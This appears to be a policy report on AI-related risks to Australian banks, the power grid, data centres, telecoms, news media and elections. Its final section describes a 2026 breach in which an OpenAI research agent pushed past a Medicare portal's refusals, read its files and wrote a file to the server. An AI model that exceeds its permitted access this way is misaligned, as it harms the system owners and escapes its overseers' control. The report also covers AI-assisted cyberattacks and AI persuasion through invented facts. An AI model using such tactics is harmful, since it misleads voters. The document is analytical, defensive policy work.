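Both regulators consider the banks financially strong, although the capital that covers their losses would not restore a deleted account. APRA's *System Risk Outlook* (2026) concluded in May that the system could withstand a deep global downturn combined with higher funding costs and operational disruptions. The RBA's *Release of Financial Stability Review* (2026) reported in October that Australian banks could keep lending in a downturn, but listed AI advances and disruptions at critical service providers among the elevated threats.

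Clare Noone, the Reserve Bank's deputy head of financial stability, said on 30 November that banks' programmes to modernise old technology also carry risk, according to CNA's *Australia's financial system faces rising risks from AI, central banker says*. Old software may contain flaws that AI can find, but moving millions of accounts to a new system can cause an outage. Delaying the move makes more sense if the bank can isolate the old system in the meantime.

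Apart from outages, the RBA also sees a risk in how AI companies are funding data centres. They are borrowing heavily, and lenders and investors could lose money if the companies' revenue is lower than expected.

APRA plans to include AI-driven disruption in a stress test for the first time in 2027. Its chair, John Lonsdale, said in November that large institutions were not yet adequately prepared, according to UA.News' *Australia’s APRA to conduct AI risk stress tests*. The test would be most useful if it simulated all four banks losing the same supplier at the same time, because a bank tested alone could assume that the other banks and the fallback provider were still working.

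### Are a few big banks easier to defend?

Supporters of the present system can argue that a few rich banks are easier to protect than a hundred small ones. A supervisor can know four banks well, and each can afford security staff that a credit union can't. CoinGeek's *Cybersecurity strains grow as AI challenges Australian banks* reports that Simon Birmingham, head of the Australian Banking Association, said banks invest billions of dollars a year in their defences. MLex's *Australian regulator warns of urgent risk of frontier AI models for banks* (2026) reports that APRA's Therese McCarthy Hockey has urged the major banks to share advanced security capabilities with smaller institutions, which suggests she thinks the smaller ones are behind.

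This is a good argument about break-ins, but size doesn't guarantee security. APRA found the weaknesses described in its April letter at large firms. A successful attack on a big bank also affects more people, and CBA alone holds more than a quarter of household deposits.

The argument doesn't address the risk from shared suppliers, but breaking up the banks wouldn't reduce that risk either. Many small Australian banks buy their payment processing from specialist companies such as Cuscal, so twenty small banks may lose payments at the same time if one processor fails. Australia would gain more from requiring its four large banks to keep separate, tested fallbacks than from having forty banks that all run on the same cloud.

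## Testing the electricity grid and other critical infrastructure

Banks and data centres keep diesel generators for short blackouts, but most shops and homes have none. A long blackout would therefore do more harm than the loss of any AI service. An assessor testing the electricity supply has to find out who can switch large parts of it on or off, and whether an attacker or a faulty AI system could reach their controls.

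### Two grids and their owners

Most Australians get their power through the National Electricity Market, which covers only the eastern and south-eastern states and the Australian Capital Territory. Its grid has about 40,000 km of transmission lines and cables and supplies more than 23 million people, according to AEMO's *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2026). Perth and the south-west of Western Australia have a separate grid. No line connects the two grids, so a blackout can't spread between them and they can't share power.

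The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs both markets. Every five minutes its computers send the large power stations in the east instructions on how much to generate. AEMO owns neither the power stations nor the lines. State governments own most of the networks in Queensland, Tasmania and Western Australia, while private companies own or lease those in Victoria, South Australia and much of New South Wales.

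Supply and demand on the grid have to match from second to second. If a power station fails, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 cycles per second, and if a large customer disconnects, it rises. When the frequency moves too far either way, equipment switches itself off to avoid damage, which can make the mismatch worse. AEMO runs the eastern grid to survive the sudden loss of its largest generating unit, Kogan Creek in Queensland, which produces about 750 megawatts (MW). One megawatt supplies very roughly a thousand homes.

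### Where control is concentrated

AEMO is the most obvious single point of control. If its dispatch computers stopped, power stations could keep running and take instructions by telephone, but balancing supply and demand would be much harder. A false instruction could do more damage than a missing one, though power station staff can refuse an order that makes no sense.

Three private companies (AGL, Origin and EnergyAustralia) and the Queensland government own many of the large power stations. Only a few lines, called interconnectors, carry power between states. A single undersea cable connects Tasmania to the mainland. It failed in December 2015 and took about six months to repair.

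Millions of solar panels and batteries are spread across people's homes, but control over them is partly concentrated in the companies that make their inverters, the devices that convert their power for household use. Many inverters take software updates and commands from their manufacturer over the internet, and Chinese companies make many of those installed in Australia. Several states also require new solar systems to accept remote orders to cut their output when the grid has too much power. This helps AEMO on mild, sunny days, but it also gives attackers another way to take control of these systems.

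Home battery capacity is growing fastest. A federal subsidy programme has added 2.4 gigawatts (GW) since July 2025, AEMO reports. Some owners let a company control their battery together with thousands of others, an arrangement called a virtual power plant. One AEMO forecast includes 5 GW of newly coordinated household equipment within ten years, more than nine times today's level.

If a company controlled 375 MW of these batteries and a faulty command switched them all from supplying power to charging, the grid would lose 375 MW of supply and gain 375 MW of demand. That 750 MW shortfall equals the loss of Kogan Creek, but no single home battery meets any threshold for a critical asset. An assessor should therefore add up the megawatts that each company can control, whoever owns the equipment.

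### How a disturbance spread in South Australia

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes brought down transmission towers in South Australia. The damaged lines caused a series of voltage dips within about two minutes. Nine wind farms had protection settings, unknown to AEMO, that limited how many dips they would ride through. These wind farms cut their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

Power flowed in from Victoria to fill the gap and overloaded the main interconnector, which disconnected to prevent damage. South Australia then had far too little generation, and the frequency fell too fast for the automatic system that cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest. About 850,000 homes and businesses lost power. Most had it back that night, but some in the north waited for days. Victoria kept its supply because the interconnector had disconnected.

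The blackout is good evidence of how several sites can fail together, although no attacker was involved. The wind farms had different owners but reacted in the same way. A bad software update to one brand of inverter could likewise make thousands of rooftop solar systems fail together. The blackout is weaker evidence of how today's grid would behave, because AEMO has since changed the wind farms' settings and South Australia has added large batteries that respond within a fraction of a second.

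### From office computers to the controls

Power companies run two kinds of computer network. The office network handles email and billing, and the operational network controls switches and generators. An attacker usually starts on the office network and looks for a way into the operational network.

| Stage | How AI could help the attacker | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the office network | Finds unpatched flaws and writes convincing emails | Fast patching, and logins that need more than a password |
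| Find a route to the operational network | Sorts stolen files for passwords and network plans | Separate networks, and equipment that lets data out but not in |
| Learn how the controls work | Explains manuals and unfamiliar software | Monitoring for unusual connections, and little standing access for contractors |
| Cause an outage | Prepares commands for many sites at once | Independent safety devices, and staff who can work the switches by hand |

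In November 2021, criminals used ransomware to attack the office network of CS Energy, which owns the Kogan Creek power station. The company separated that network from its other systems and kept generating electricity. In Ukraine in December 2015, attackers used stolen staff passwords for remote access to open switches at three power companies, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours.

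An attacker can disrupt infrastructure without taking control of the equipment. In November 2023 the port operator DP World Australia found an intruder in its systems and disconnected them from the internet, which stopped trucks from collecting or delivering containers for about three days at terminals that handle about 40% of the country's container trade. Water systems can be more exposed. In 2000 a former contractor in Queensland used a laptop and a radio to release hundreds of thousands of litres of sewage.

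AI probably helps most in the first two stages of an attack, because office software is similar everywhere, while control systems differ from site to site. An AI-assisted attack that blacks out part of a city is plausible. To black out a state, an attacker would have to control several sites at the right moment, or something those sites share, and also stop crews from restoring power by hand. Separating the office and control networks also protects against a company's own AI agent, provided nobody gives the agent access to both. ASD already advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

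### Warnings about state-linked intruders

In February 2024 the Five Eyes cyber agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had hidden in American energy, water, transport and communications networks, in some cases for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. For Australia, they said only that its infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity.

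In November 2025, Mike Burgess, the head of the domestic security agency ASIO, said that one group of Chinese hackers had been probing Australia's critical infrastructure and that a second, Salt Typhoon, had probed its telecommunications networks. China rejected the accusation. Probing can mean anything from scanning for weaknesses to testing a stolen password. No public evidence shows that either group gained control of Australian grid equipment, but security agencies have reasons to keep such evidence secret, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring.

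The connection with AI is more recent. The same month, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations around the world. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. With AI, a group once limited by its number of skilled staff may now be able to try to attack far more targets, including small water utilities it previously ignored.

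### What the SOCI Act requires

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, or SOCI Act, covers assets in eleven sectors:

- energy, water and sewerage, and transport;
- communications, and data storage or processing;
- financial services, health care, and food and grocery;
- defence industry, higher education and research, and space technology.

Within a sector, it applies only to assets that meet a legal test. For electricity, these include networks that serve at least 100,000 customers and power stations of at least 30 MW connected to a wholesale market.

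Many owners of critical infrastructure must have a risk management programme that covers cyber attacks, untrustworthy staff, weak suppliers, and physical and natural hazards. Their boards must approve a report on it each year. This makes directors pay attention, but a company can complete the paperwork without testing whether its staff could run a substation by hand.

Operators must also report cyber incidents. They have 12 hours after becoming aware of an incident that significantly disrupts an essential service, and 72 hours for a less serious one, such as a theft of operational data that doesn't interrupt the power supply. These deadlines do little about an intruder who stays hidden for five years, because they start only when someone notices the incident.

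In a serious incident, the government can demand information, order an operator to act, or send in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) to act on the operator's systems. ASD can intervene only as a last resort, after the minister finds that the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident and the prime minister and defence minister agree. ASD's staff can remove an intruder from a network, but they aren't trained to restart a power station, so the operator's engineers would still have to do that.

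### AI suppliers and agents under the Act

The SOCI Act was not written for AI developers. A grid company that relies on a foreign model has to consider the supplier in its risk programme, but that duty falls on the grid company, not the supplier. Mondaq's *Foreign Investment In Australian Data Centres* (2026) explains that a data centre in Australia may itself be critical infrastructure if it stores or processes data for government or other critical operators. It may then have to register, report cyber incidents and maintain a risk programme. A model served from Oregon would fall outside the Act, which excludes assets located abroad.

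It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers break-ins by AI agents. The duty depends on unauthorised access to a system or unauthorised interference with it, and the Act treats access as unauthorised when "a person" was not entitled to cause it. If an outside company's agent broke into a water utility while pursuing some harmless task, a court could treat the company as the person responsible, but this will remain uncertain until a case tests it.

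If a water utility's own AI agent, using valid permissions, misread a sensor and shut down the pumps, customers would lose water. But there might be no unauthorised access, and so perhaps no duty to report within 12 hours. The government could still intervene, because amendments in 2024 extended its powers to give directions beyond cyber incidents. Parliament could close the reporting gap by requiring a report whenever automated software disrupts an essential service, whatever the cause.

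Information Age reports that a government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for AI companies. It would apply if a model caused harm and the company that developed it had taken no reasonable steps to prevent that harm, even if no human attacker was found. The government accepted the review's recommendations in November 2026, but on this point it has agreed only to consider options for reform.

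### How much power data centres will need

The eastern market has about 165 data centres, according to AEMO's *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026). They used about 5 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in the year to June 2026, or 3% of the market's total. One terawatt-hour would supply roughly 170,000 homes for a year. In its most likely scenario, AEMO expects 15 TWh by 2029–30 and 34 TWh, or 13% of the total, by 2035–36. These figures include ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

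Hardly any of this data centre demand is in the west. Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026), a joint forecast with AEMO, puts today's national total only 0.1 TWh above the eastern total.

Developers have proposed far more data centre capacity than AEMO expects them to build. AEMO knows of 225 projects with a combined capacity of 67 GW. Its forecast load of 34 TWh a year averages about 3.9 GW, and it assumes that mature centres use about half of their grid connection, so the forecast load would require about 7.8 GW of connections. That is less than an eighth of the proposed capacity, and existing centres already account for some of it. Of the projects under development in AEMO's 2025 forecast, 36% have since been cancelled.

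The forecast could be far too high or too low, and where the data centres go matters as much as their total demand. New South Wales has 66% of current demand and Victoria 30%. If only well-advanced power projects go ahead, AEMO expects both states to miss its reliability standard from 2030–31. The standard allows an average shortfall of 0.002% of annual energy demand. If government-backed projects are delivered on time, both states would meet it until 2033–34.

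Victorian officials told their energy minister in March that the state's plan to attract data centres posed a "major structural challenge", according to The Straits Times' *Australian energy officials warned of data centre risk*. They also warned that the government lacked oversight of how projects would affect the grid. Power distributors must now alert the minister before connecting a project above 30 MW.

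### If the data centres disconnect at once

A data centre that detects a voltage dip may switch to its own batteries within a fraction of a second. Its computers keep running, but the grid suddenly loses that demand. If a large centre were using half of a 500 MW connection, its disconnection would remove 250 MW of demand. That is a third of the 750 MW of generation that the eastern grid is prepared to lose from its largest generating unit, so one such disconnection would cause only a minor problem.

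However, one fault can affect many centres. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to disconnect within moments, removing some 1,500 MW of demand. The table shows what would happen if every centre in New South Wales did the same, assuming the state keeps its 66% share.

| Year to June | Average data-centre load, eastern market | New South Wales share | Compared with 750 MW |
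|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 570 MW | 380 MW | half |
| 2030 | 1,710 MW | 1,130 MW | 1.5 times |
| 2036 | 3,880 MW | 2,560 MW | 3.4 times |

They are unlikely to all disconnect together, but by 2036 fewer than a third would have to. The comparison also makes the grid look more resilient than it is, because AEMO holds separate reserves for lost generation and lost demand. It bases the reserve for lost demand on the largest load that a single fault would normally disconnect, such as part of an aluminium smelter. That load is usually well below 750 MW. Grid batteries could absorb much of the surplus power if they weren't already full.

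The cheapest remedy is to require data centres to stay connected during brief grid faults. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market's rules, proposed such a standard in March 2026, according to PV Tech's *Australia to legally require large data centres to become net-generators of renewable energy*. The standard would help even if AI demand grew more slowly than AEMO expects, and it is much easier to impose before a centre is built.

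### The rule that data centres must supply their own power

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the next generation of large data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, mainly by paying for new renewable generation. They would also have to pay their full connection costs and use less power when the grid is under strain. The government plans to put these requirements into law in early 2027 as part of the AI Standards.

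A consultation paper in September set out which centres might be covered, as summarised in Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026):

| Grid connection | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 30 MW | Exempt |
| 30–100 MW | Basic requirements, still undecided |
| Above 100 MW, or a company's sites totalling 150 MW or more | Full requirements |

Each large centre would surrender renewable energy certificates equal to its annual use, but annual matching does not ensure that power is generated when the centre needs it. A centre that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. A solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would need a capacity of 400 MW to match that. It would produce a large surplus at midday and nothing at 8 pm, when the centre would still need 100 MW from other sources.

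The market commission has recommended separate certificates for different periods of the day, according to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026). A centre would then have to pay for renewable power in the evening too, which should encourage batteries and wind farms. The power rule covers how much energy a centre uses, so it won't stop a centre from disconnecting during a fault. Exempt sites add to this risk, since a company with five 29 MW centres would have 145 MW of connections but stay below both thresholds.

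The states have already weakened the rule. Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026) reports that Albanese agreed at an August meeting of national and state leaders that Queensland and the Northern Territory would not have to require renewable energy. This matters little today because Queensland has about 1% of the eastern market's data-centre demand, but developers may prefer Queensland if gas or coal power lets them build sooner. New South Wales and Victoria have their own policies, and Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Data Centre Regulation In Australia* (2026) notes that Victoria's could change after its November election.

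### The proposed infrastructure licence

A parliamentary committee on AI has proposed a licence for facilities such as large data centres, to enforce national standards on power, water and location. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee also wants the government to consider whether major projects should reserve some computing capacity for public uses. The committee did not say who would need a licence, who would issue it or how it would fit with planning approval.

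Planning approval is a poor way to keep checking a data centre after it opens, and a licence could do this better. For example, the regulator could require a test of how the centre responds to a voltage dip, and require it again when the owner installs new chips. But the regulator would need penalties short of cancelling the licence, because shutting a centre that held hospital records would harm patients before it harmed the owner.

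Independent MP Andrew Gee would go much further. His private member's bill would stop construction of new AI data centres and major expansions until parliament sets up safeguards, and would require shutdown controls for some advanced AI systems, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026). A pause would slow growth in electricity demand, but existing centres would keep running and Australians would keep using models hosted abroad. The bill has not been scheduled for further debate.

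### Telecommunications

Power companies use telecommunications networks to monitor substations and direct repair crews, and banks use them to approve payments. Telstra, Optus and TPG run the main mobile networks. In November 2023 a fault during a routine software upgrade cut off about 10 million Optus customers for much of a day. Shops couldn't take some card payments, trains stopped in Melbourne, and more than 2,000 people couldn't reach the emergency number. In September 2025 another failed Optus upgrade blocked hundreds of emergency calls, and authorities linked deaths to the failure.

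Both outages, like CrowdStrike's, came from a software change that went wrong. An AI agent that manages network equipment could make such a change faster and across more sites than an engineer could, unless it has to test each change on a small part of the network first.

The electricity grid also depends on telecommunications. Many mobile towers have batteries that last only a few hours, so a long blackout cuts off the phones that crews need to restore power. Grid companies keep private radio and fibre links for this reason. An assessor should ask them to restore power in an exercise with the public networks switched off, and should check that the private links don't share a cable or supplier with the public ones.

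## Testing the news media and elections

People rely on the news to find out what has happened and what to do in a blackout or bank failure, and to judge the candidates in an election campaign. AI can do damage here by spreading false stories or changing people's minds, without hacking into any system. The extent of the damage depends partly on who is left to correct false stories and whether voters would see the corrections.

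### Who owns the news

Four companies (News Corp, Nine, Seven West Media and Australian Community Media) took 84% of Australian newspaper revenue in 2022, and News Corp alone took 54%, according to Campbell, Long and Predavec's *Newspaper competition in Australia* (2025). In June 2026 News Corp controlled 11 newspapers covered by the media ownership rules, including the main dailies in Brisbane, Adelaide, Hobart and Darwin, according to the media regulator ACMA's chart *Media interests News Corporation* (2026). Only Sydney and Melbourne have two competing city dailies of similar size.

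Seven, Nine and Ten run the commercial television networks, and the government funds two public broadcasters, the ABC and SBS. In January 2026 Seven West Media merged with Southern Cross, the largest commercial radio company. The people and companies behind the merged group are each in a position to control 35% of the outlets covered by the ownership rules, according to ACMA's *Indicator 1* (2026). The group has a newspaper, a television station and a radio station in Perth, a combination that no owner could control in the same market until 2017.

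That 35% is a share of outlets, not audiences. The rules cover only 13% of professional news outlets, and no online ones. Newspaper audiences are also smaller than the revenue figures suggest. Nine's Sydney Morning Herald has the widest reach, at 13.3% of the population a week in print and online, according to Roy Morgan's *News Print and Cross-Platform Readership, June 2026* (2026). The Australian, News Corp's most widely read title, reaches 8.8%.

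According to 360info, the ranking that places Australia's media as the second most concentrated, after Brazil, covers only nine countries, although campaigners often describe it as a world ranking. A better measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. Taipei Times (2020) gave a figure of 3,280 for Australian newspapers, based on readership. That is about as concentrated as a market split equally among three companies, which would score 3,333.

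### How people now find news

For *Digital News Report* (2026), Park, McGuinness and colleagues surveyed 2,025 Australians in January and February, with financial support from Google. Television was the most common news source, used by 57% in a week, but social media had risen nine percentage points in a year to 56%. Nine per cent used AI chatbots for news, up from 6% and equal to the international average. Children and teenagers may use AI for news far more than adults do. More than a third of Australians aged 10 to 17 use generative AI for news, according to Western Sydney University's *Young Australians are getting news from AI as often as news websites* (2026).

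Only 21% of people trust news on social media and 19% trust news from chatbots, compared with 43% who trust news in general. Chatbot users trust news from chatbots more than other people do, so the public's general distrust does little to protect those who rely on them.

### Three ways AI could distort what voters learn

Newsroom closures leave fewer people to check a false story. More than 350 outlets closed or shrank in five years, according to the Reuters Institute's *Australia* (2026), and Nine cut about 50 news jobs in November 2025. The fact-checking unit run by the ABC and RMIT University closed in 2024. If each newsroom had a 30% chance of investigating a false video of a local mayor, the chance that at least one of four independent newsrooms would do so is 76%. If the four mastheads shared a single reporter, the chance would be only 30%.

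Chatbots put a foreign company between the newsroom and the reader. Of the Australians who use them for news, 45% have asked for a summary and 44% for the latest news. The developer decides which outlets the chatbot draws on. News Corp has licensed its journalism to OpenAI since 2024, and if a chatbot favours the outlets its developer pays, News Corp's share of the answers could exceed its share of readers. One error can also reach everyone who asks the same question. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported that journalists had found a significant problem in 45% of four AI assistants' answers about the news, though newer models may do better.

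The third danger is cheap, tailored persuasion. A party or a foreign government could use AI to talk separately with thousands of voters and respond to each one's worries.

### How persuasive AI is

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It included four experiments with 6,923 paid participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The software randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI persuader, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

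| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

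Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also very bad at telling which persuaders had made things up. A dishonest campaign would therefore lose little by letting its AI invent facts, unless a journalist or an opponent caught it.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when it costs them very little.

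Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. A campaign could limit this fading by contacting people in the last week before they vote, although many Australians vote early.

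The study didn't measure votes. Its participants were paid to read and reply, and few voters would spend 14 minutes on a stranger's messages without pay. In a real campaign, both sides could use AI, and some of the persuasion would cancel out.

A federal electorate has about 120,000 voters. Suppose a party's AI holds a full conversation with 5% of them (6,000 people), and 2% of those (120 people) switch their vote to the party from its main rival. The margin between the two parties would move by 240 votes. Both percentages are guesses. A shift of that size would not change the result in most seats, but in 2025 the Sydney seat of Bradfield was decided by 26 votes. At the £140 an hour the researchers paid canvassers, 6,000 conversations of 14 minutes would cost £196,000, while AI would probably cost a tiny fraction of that.

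### What happened at recent elections

Nobody has shown that AI-made content changed the result of the 2025 federal election. In *Managing electoral disinformation*, Maley found no false claim of any kind that substantially affected the overall result. A federal taskforce on electoral integrity identified no interference that compromised the running of the election.

Fakes circulated, but the known examples were fairly crude. RMIT's *The Repost #1* (2025) reproduced one, an AI image of the Greens leader, Adam Bandt, holding a sign that said he hated veterans. ADM+S's *2025 Australian Election Advertising on Social Media* reports that researchers who collected election advertising also found scams and impersonation. Misinformation and "astroturfing", where paid campaigners pose as ordinary citizens, don't need AI, and the researchers' report describes both as rife, according to The Point's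 *Perfectly legal to lie* (2026).

False information may have harmed confidence more than it changed votes. For *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions*, Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 adults around the election. Almost half said false information about candidates and parties had spread online, and 44% thought AI would make elections less fair. These people tended to be less satisfied with democracy and less confident in the federal government. But people who already distrust the government may be more likely to judge information false, so the survey can't show which came first. Confidence in the counting of votes remained high.

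State campaigns offer less evidence. Before Victoria's November 2026 election, the Liberals posted an unflattering edit of an interview with the Labor premier, Ben Carroll, which drew more than 3 million views within a week, according to HeadTopics' *Victorian election campaign lacks substance as leaders rely on social media stunts*. Victoria has 4.7 million voters, but the view count will include repeat views and views from outside the state. The clip was real footage, selectively edited, so a law against deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people) would not have covered it.

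Evidence from abroad is consistent with this. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) found in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* that 5.86% of election images on three platforms were deepfakes, but most were harmless and the harmful ones drew little attention. A deepfake released just before a vote is more worrying. Days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, one showed a candidate withdrawing from the race, according to Britain's Electoral Commission.

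### How well the existing safeguards work

Australians vote on paper. About 100,000 people count the ballots by hand, and candidates send observers. An attacker with AI can't change that count from overseas, and if a fake video shows officials destroying votes, the ballots still exist for a recount. But paper ballots don't protect voters from being misled by lies about a candidate before they vote.

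Compulsory voting helps against lies meant to keep people at home. A false message that a polling place has closed is less likely to deter someone who faces a fine for not voting. But compulsory voting also brings in people who follow politics less closely, and they may be easier to mislead about whom to support.

The Australian Electoral Commission is independent and widely trusted. In 2025 it answered nine false claims on a public register, including one that six million ballot papers had gone missing. Its authority is mostly limited to the voting process, so it can correct a false polling date but not a fabricated recording of a candidate insulting pensioners. The High Court has read the ban on misleading voters to cover how they cast a vote, but not how they decide whom to vote for.

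That leaves the correction to the candidate and the news media, especially the ABC and SBS, which remain the country's most trusted news sources. But Park and colleagues found that 39% of right-wing news consumers think public service media have a negative effect on society. A correction from the ABC alone may therefore miss the people most likely to believe a lie that favours the right.

### Labels and deepfake offences

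In December 2025 the federal government published voluntary guidance for businesses on labelling AI-made content (Australian Government, 2026). New South Wales went further in March 2026 and, following South Australia, created two offences (Biometric Update, *NSW criminalizes political deepfakes ahead of 2027 elections*, 2026). The first bans publishing, during an election period, digital material that shows a real person doing something they didn't do. The second bans publishing realistic AI images of people, events or places without a label.

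An organisation faces a fine of up to A$33,000 for the first offence and A$11,000 for the second, which is small for a party that spends millions on a campaign. An individual also risks six months in prison, but neither penalty would deter a foreign government.

Labels work better on fake pictures than on arguments. A viewer who learns that a video is fabricated has a reason to disregard it, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. Enforcement is also difficult because, as Australia's science agency warned, deepfake detection software has major flaws (NE Times, *Deepfakes harder to detect spurring election concerns*, 2025). Before the May 2026 elections, Britain's Electoral Commission ran a detection pilot in which a human analyst checked each suspected fake. Australia could run a similar pilot without creating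 a new offence.

News Times' *Rise of AI slop and pink slime journalism poses risk* (2026) reports that some experts want election authorities to consider banning all AI-generated content during campaigns. Such a ban would also prevent a small party from using AI to translate an honest leaflet.

### Truth in advertising and the withdrawn misinformation bill

Federal law doesn't require political advertising to be true. South Australia has banned misleading statements of fact in election advertising since 1985. The federal government introduced a similar bill in November 2024, but parliament never debated it and it lapsed before the election. Independent members have since reintroduced it.

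Maley gives the idea only limited support. A panel would have had two days to judge complaints, which he considers absurdly short for a proper investigation. The minister would have recommended most of the panel's members, and people with a party background were not barred. Material that politicians pay for from their parliamentary allowances would have been exempt.

The main legal obstacle is the implied freedom of political communication. Australia's constitution has no general right to free speech, but the High Court has held that voters must be able to discuss government freely in order to choose one. A law that restricts political communication must therefore serve a legitimate purpose and go no further than necessary. South Australia's rule survived a challenge in the state's Supreme Court in 1995, which suggests that a narrow ban on false statements of fact in paid advertising can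 be valid.

The misinformation bill of 2024 was much broader. It would have let ACMA require digital platforms to keep records and follow enforceable rules on content that was reasonably verifiable as false and likely to cause serious harm, including harm to an election. The platforms, not ACMA, would have decided what to do about most individual posts. The government withdrew the bill in November 2024 because it didn't have the votes in the Senate.

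Opponents argued that platforms would remove lawful opinions to avoid large fines, and that the state should not oversee decisions about what is true. Supporters answered that the platforms already decide what people see, with no public oversight. The opponents' objection is strong for contested claims, such as the side effects of a policy, but weak for a false polling date. Since the withdrawal, Australia has relied on a voluntary industry code. Maley lists Google, Microsoft and TikTok among its signatories, but not X or OpenAI.

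A narrower law could cover false statements about the voting process and fabricated recordings of candidates, with a court making the final decision. It would miss most misleading political content, but it would be easier to defend in the High Court and faster to apply.

### Paying for news

The government has also tried to keep newsrooms open. Under its proposed News Bargaining Incentive, large digital platforms would pay a percentage of their Australian revenue, less whatever they spent on deals with news publishers. The proposal was still in consultation in June 2026. Whether AI developers should pay to train on news articles is a separate copyright question. Another programme, worth A$180.5 million, funds journalism directly. It includes A$33 million over three years for Australian Associated Press, a news agency that still does fact-checking.

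Commercial deals may favour big publishers, because a platform can satisfy the scheme with a few large contracts. Direct grants can go to towns that have lost their newspaper. They also avoid the free-speech problem, provided ministers don't choose the recipients.

### Does concentrated ownership make AI more dangerous?

The usual argument is that concentrated ownership lets one mistake spread widely, as it could among banks that share an AI model. Brisbane, Adelaide and Hobart have no rival daily to contradict an error shared by News Corp's papers. Automation has already gone wrong on a small scale. On a News Corp local page, Campbell and colleagues found apparently machine-made traffic reports that described every incident as "Notavailable".

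The opposing view is that people faced with endless AI-made content need a few news outlets they recognise. Some evidence supports this. Trust in the news people choose for themselves rose five points to 54% in 2026, far above trust in social media. Large newsrooms can also afford lawyers and specialist reporters, while the influencers who now supply news to 43% of Australians follow no common standard. But trusted outlets can still be wrong, and a trusted newspaper that publishes a fake will do more harm than an unknown website that does the same.

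Media owners don't seem able to decide national elections. In 2025 the main News Corp papers and Seven West's titles endorsed the Coalition, and Labor increased its majority substantially. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters simply follow newspaper endorsements, though one election can't show what would have happened without them.

Concentrated media ownership matters more in local politics than in national politics. The ABC, SBS, Nine, News Corp and many smaller outlets would be investigating a deepfake of the prime minister within the hour. In 2024, 29 council areas had no local news outlet and another 111 had only outlets owned by the big companies. Before New South Wales votes in March 2027, an assessor could pick ten country electorates and ask who would check a fake video of a candidate posted on the Friday night before polling day.

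## Detecting and handling an AI incident: the 2026 Medicare portal breach

Unlike a fake video, which does damage only if people watch it, an AI agent can break into a computer without anyone noticing for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent did this at Services Australia, the agency that runs welfare payments and Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The case is unusually well documented because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament.

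### What the agent reached

OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of its public products, and had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on the tabled documents. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), it tried Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which researchers use to look up national totals. The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent still gained access.

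The agent obtained non-public statistics and a list of internal files, read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The portal was a standalone site that held totals rather than anyone's medical history.

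The breach was minor in terms of the data lost. By comparison, the 2022 attack on the insurer Medibank exposed personal information about 9.7 million people, and the 2024 attack on the prescription service MediSecure exposed that of 12.9 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The test file is more worrying than the statistics, because an intruder who can write to a server may be able to change what the server does.

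Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent might also have interacted with the websites of the Institute, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. His deputy, Richard Marles, said these interactions seemed "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That description understates the failed attempt at the Institute. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, one more than Albanese had named.

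### Where the time went

| Stage | Dates (2026) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 18 June to 12 August | 55 days |
| OpenAI's record until its email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
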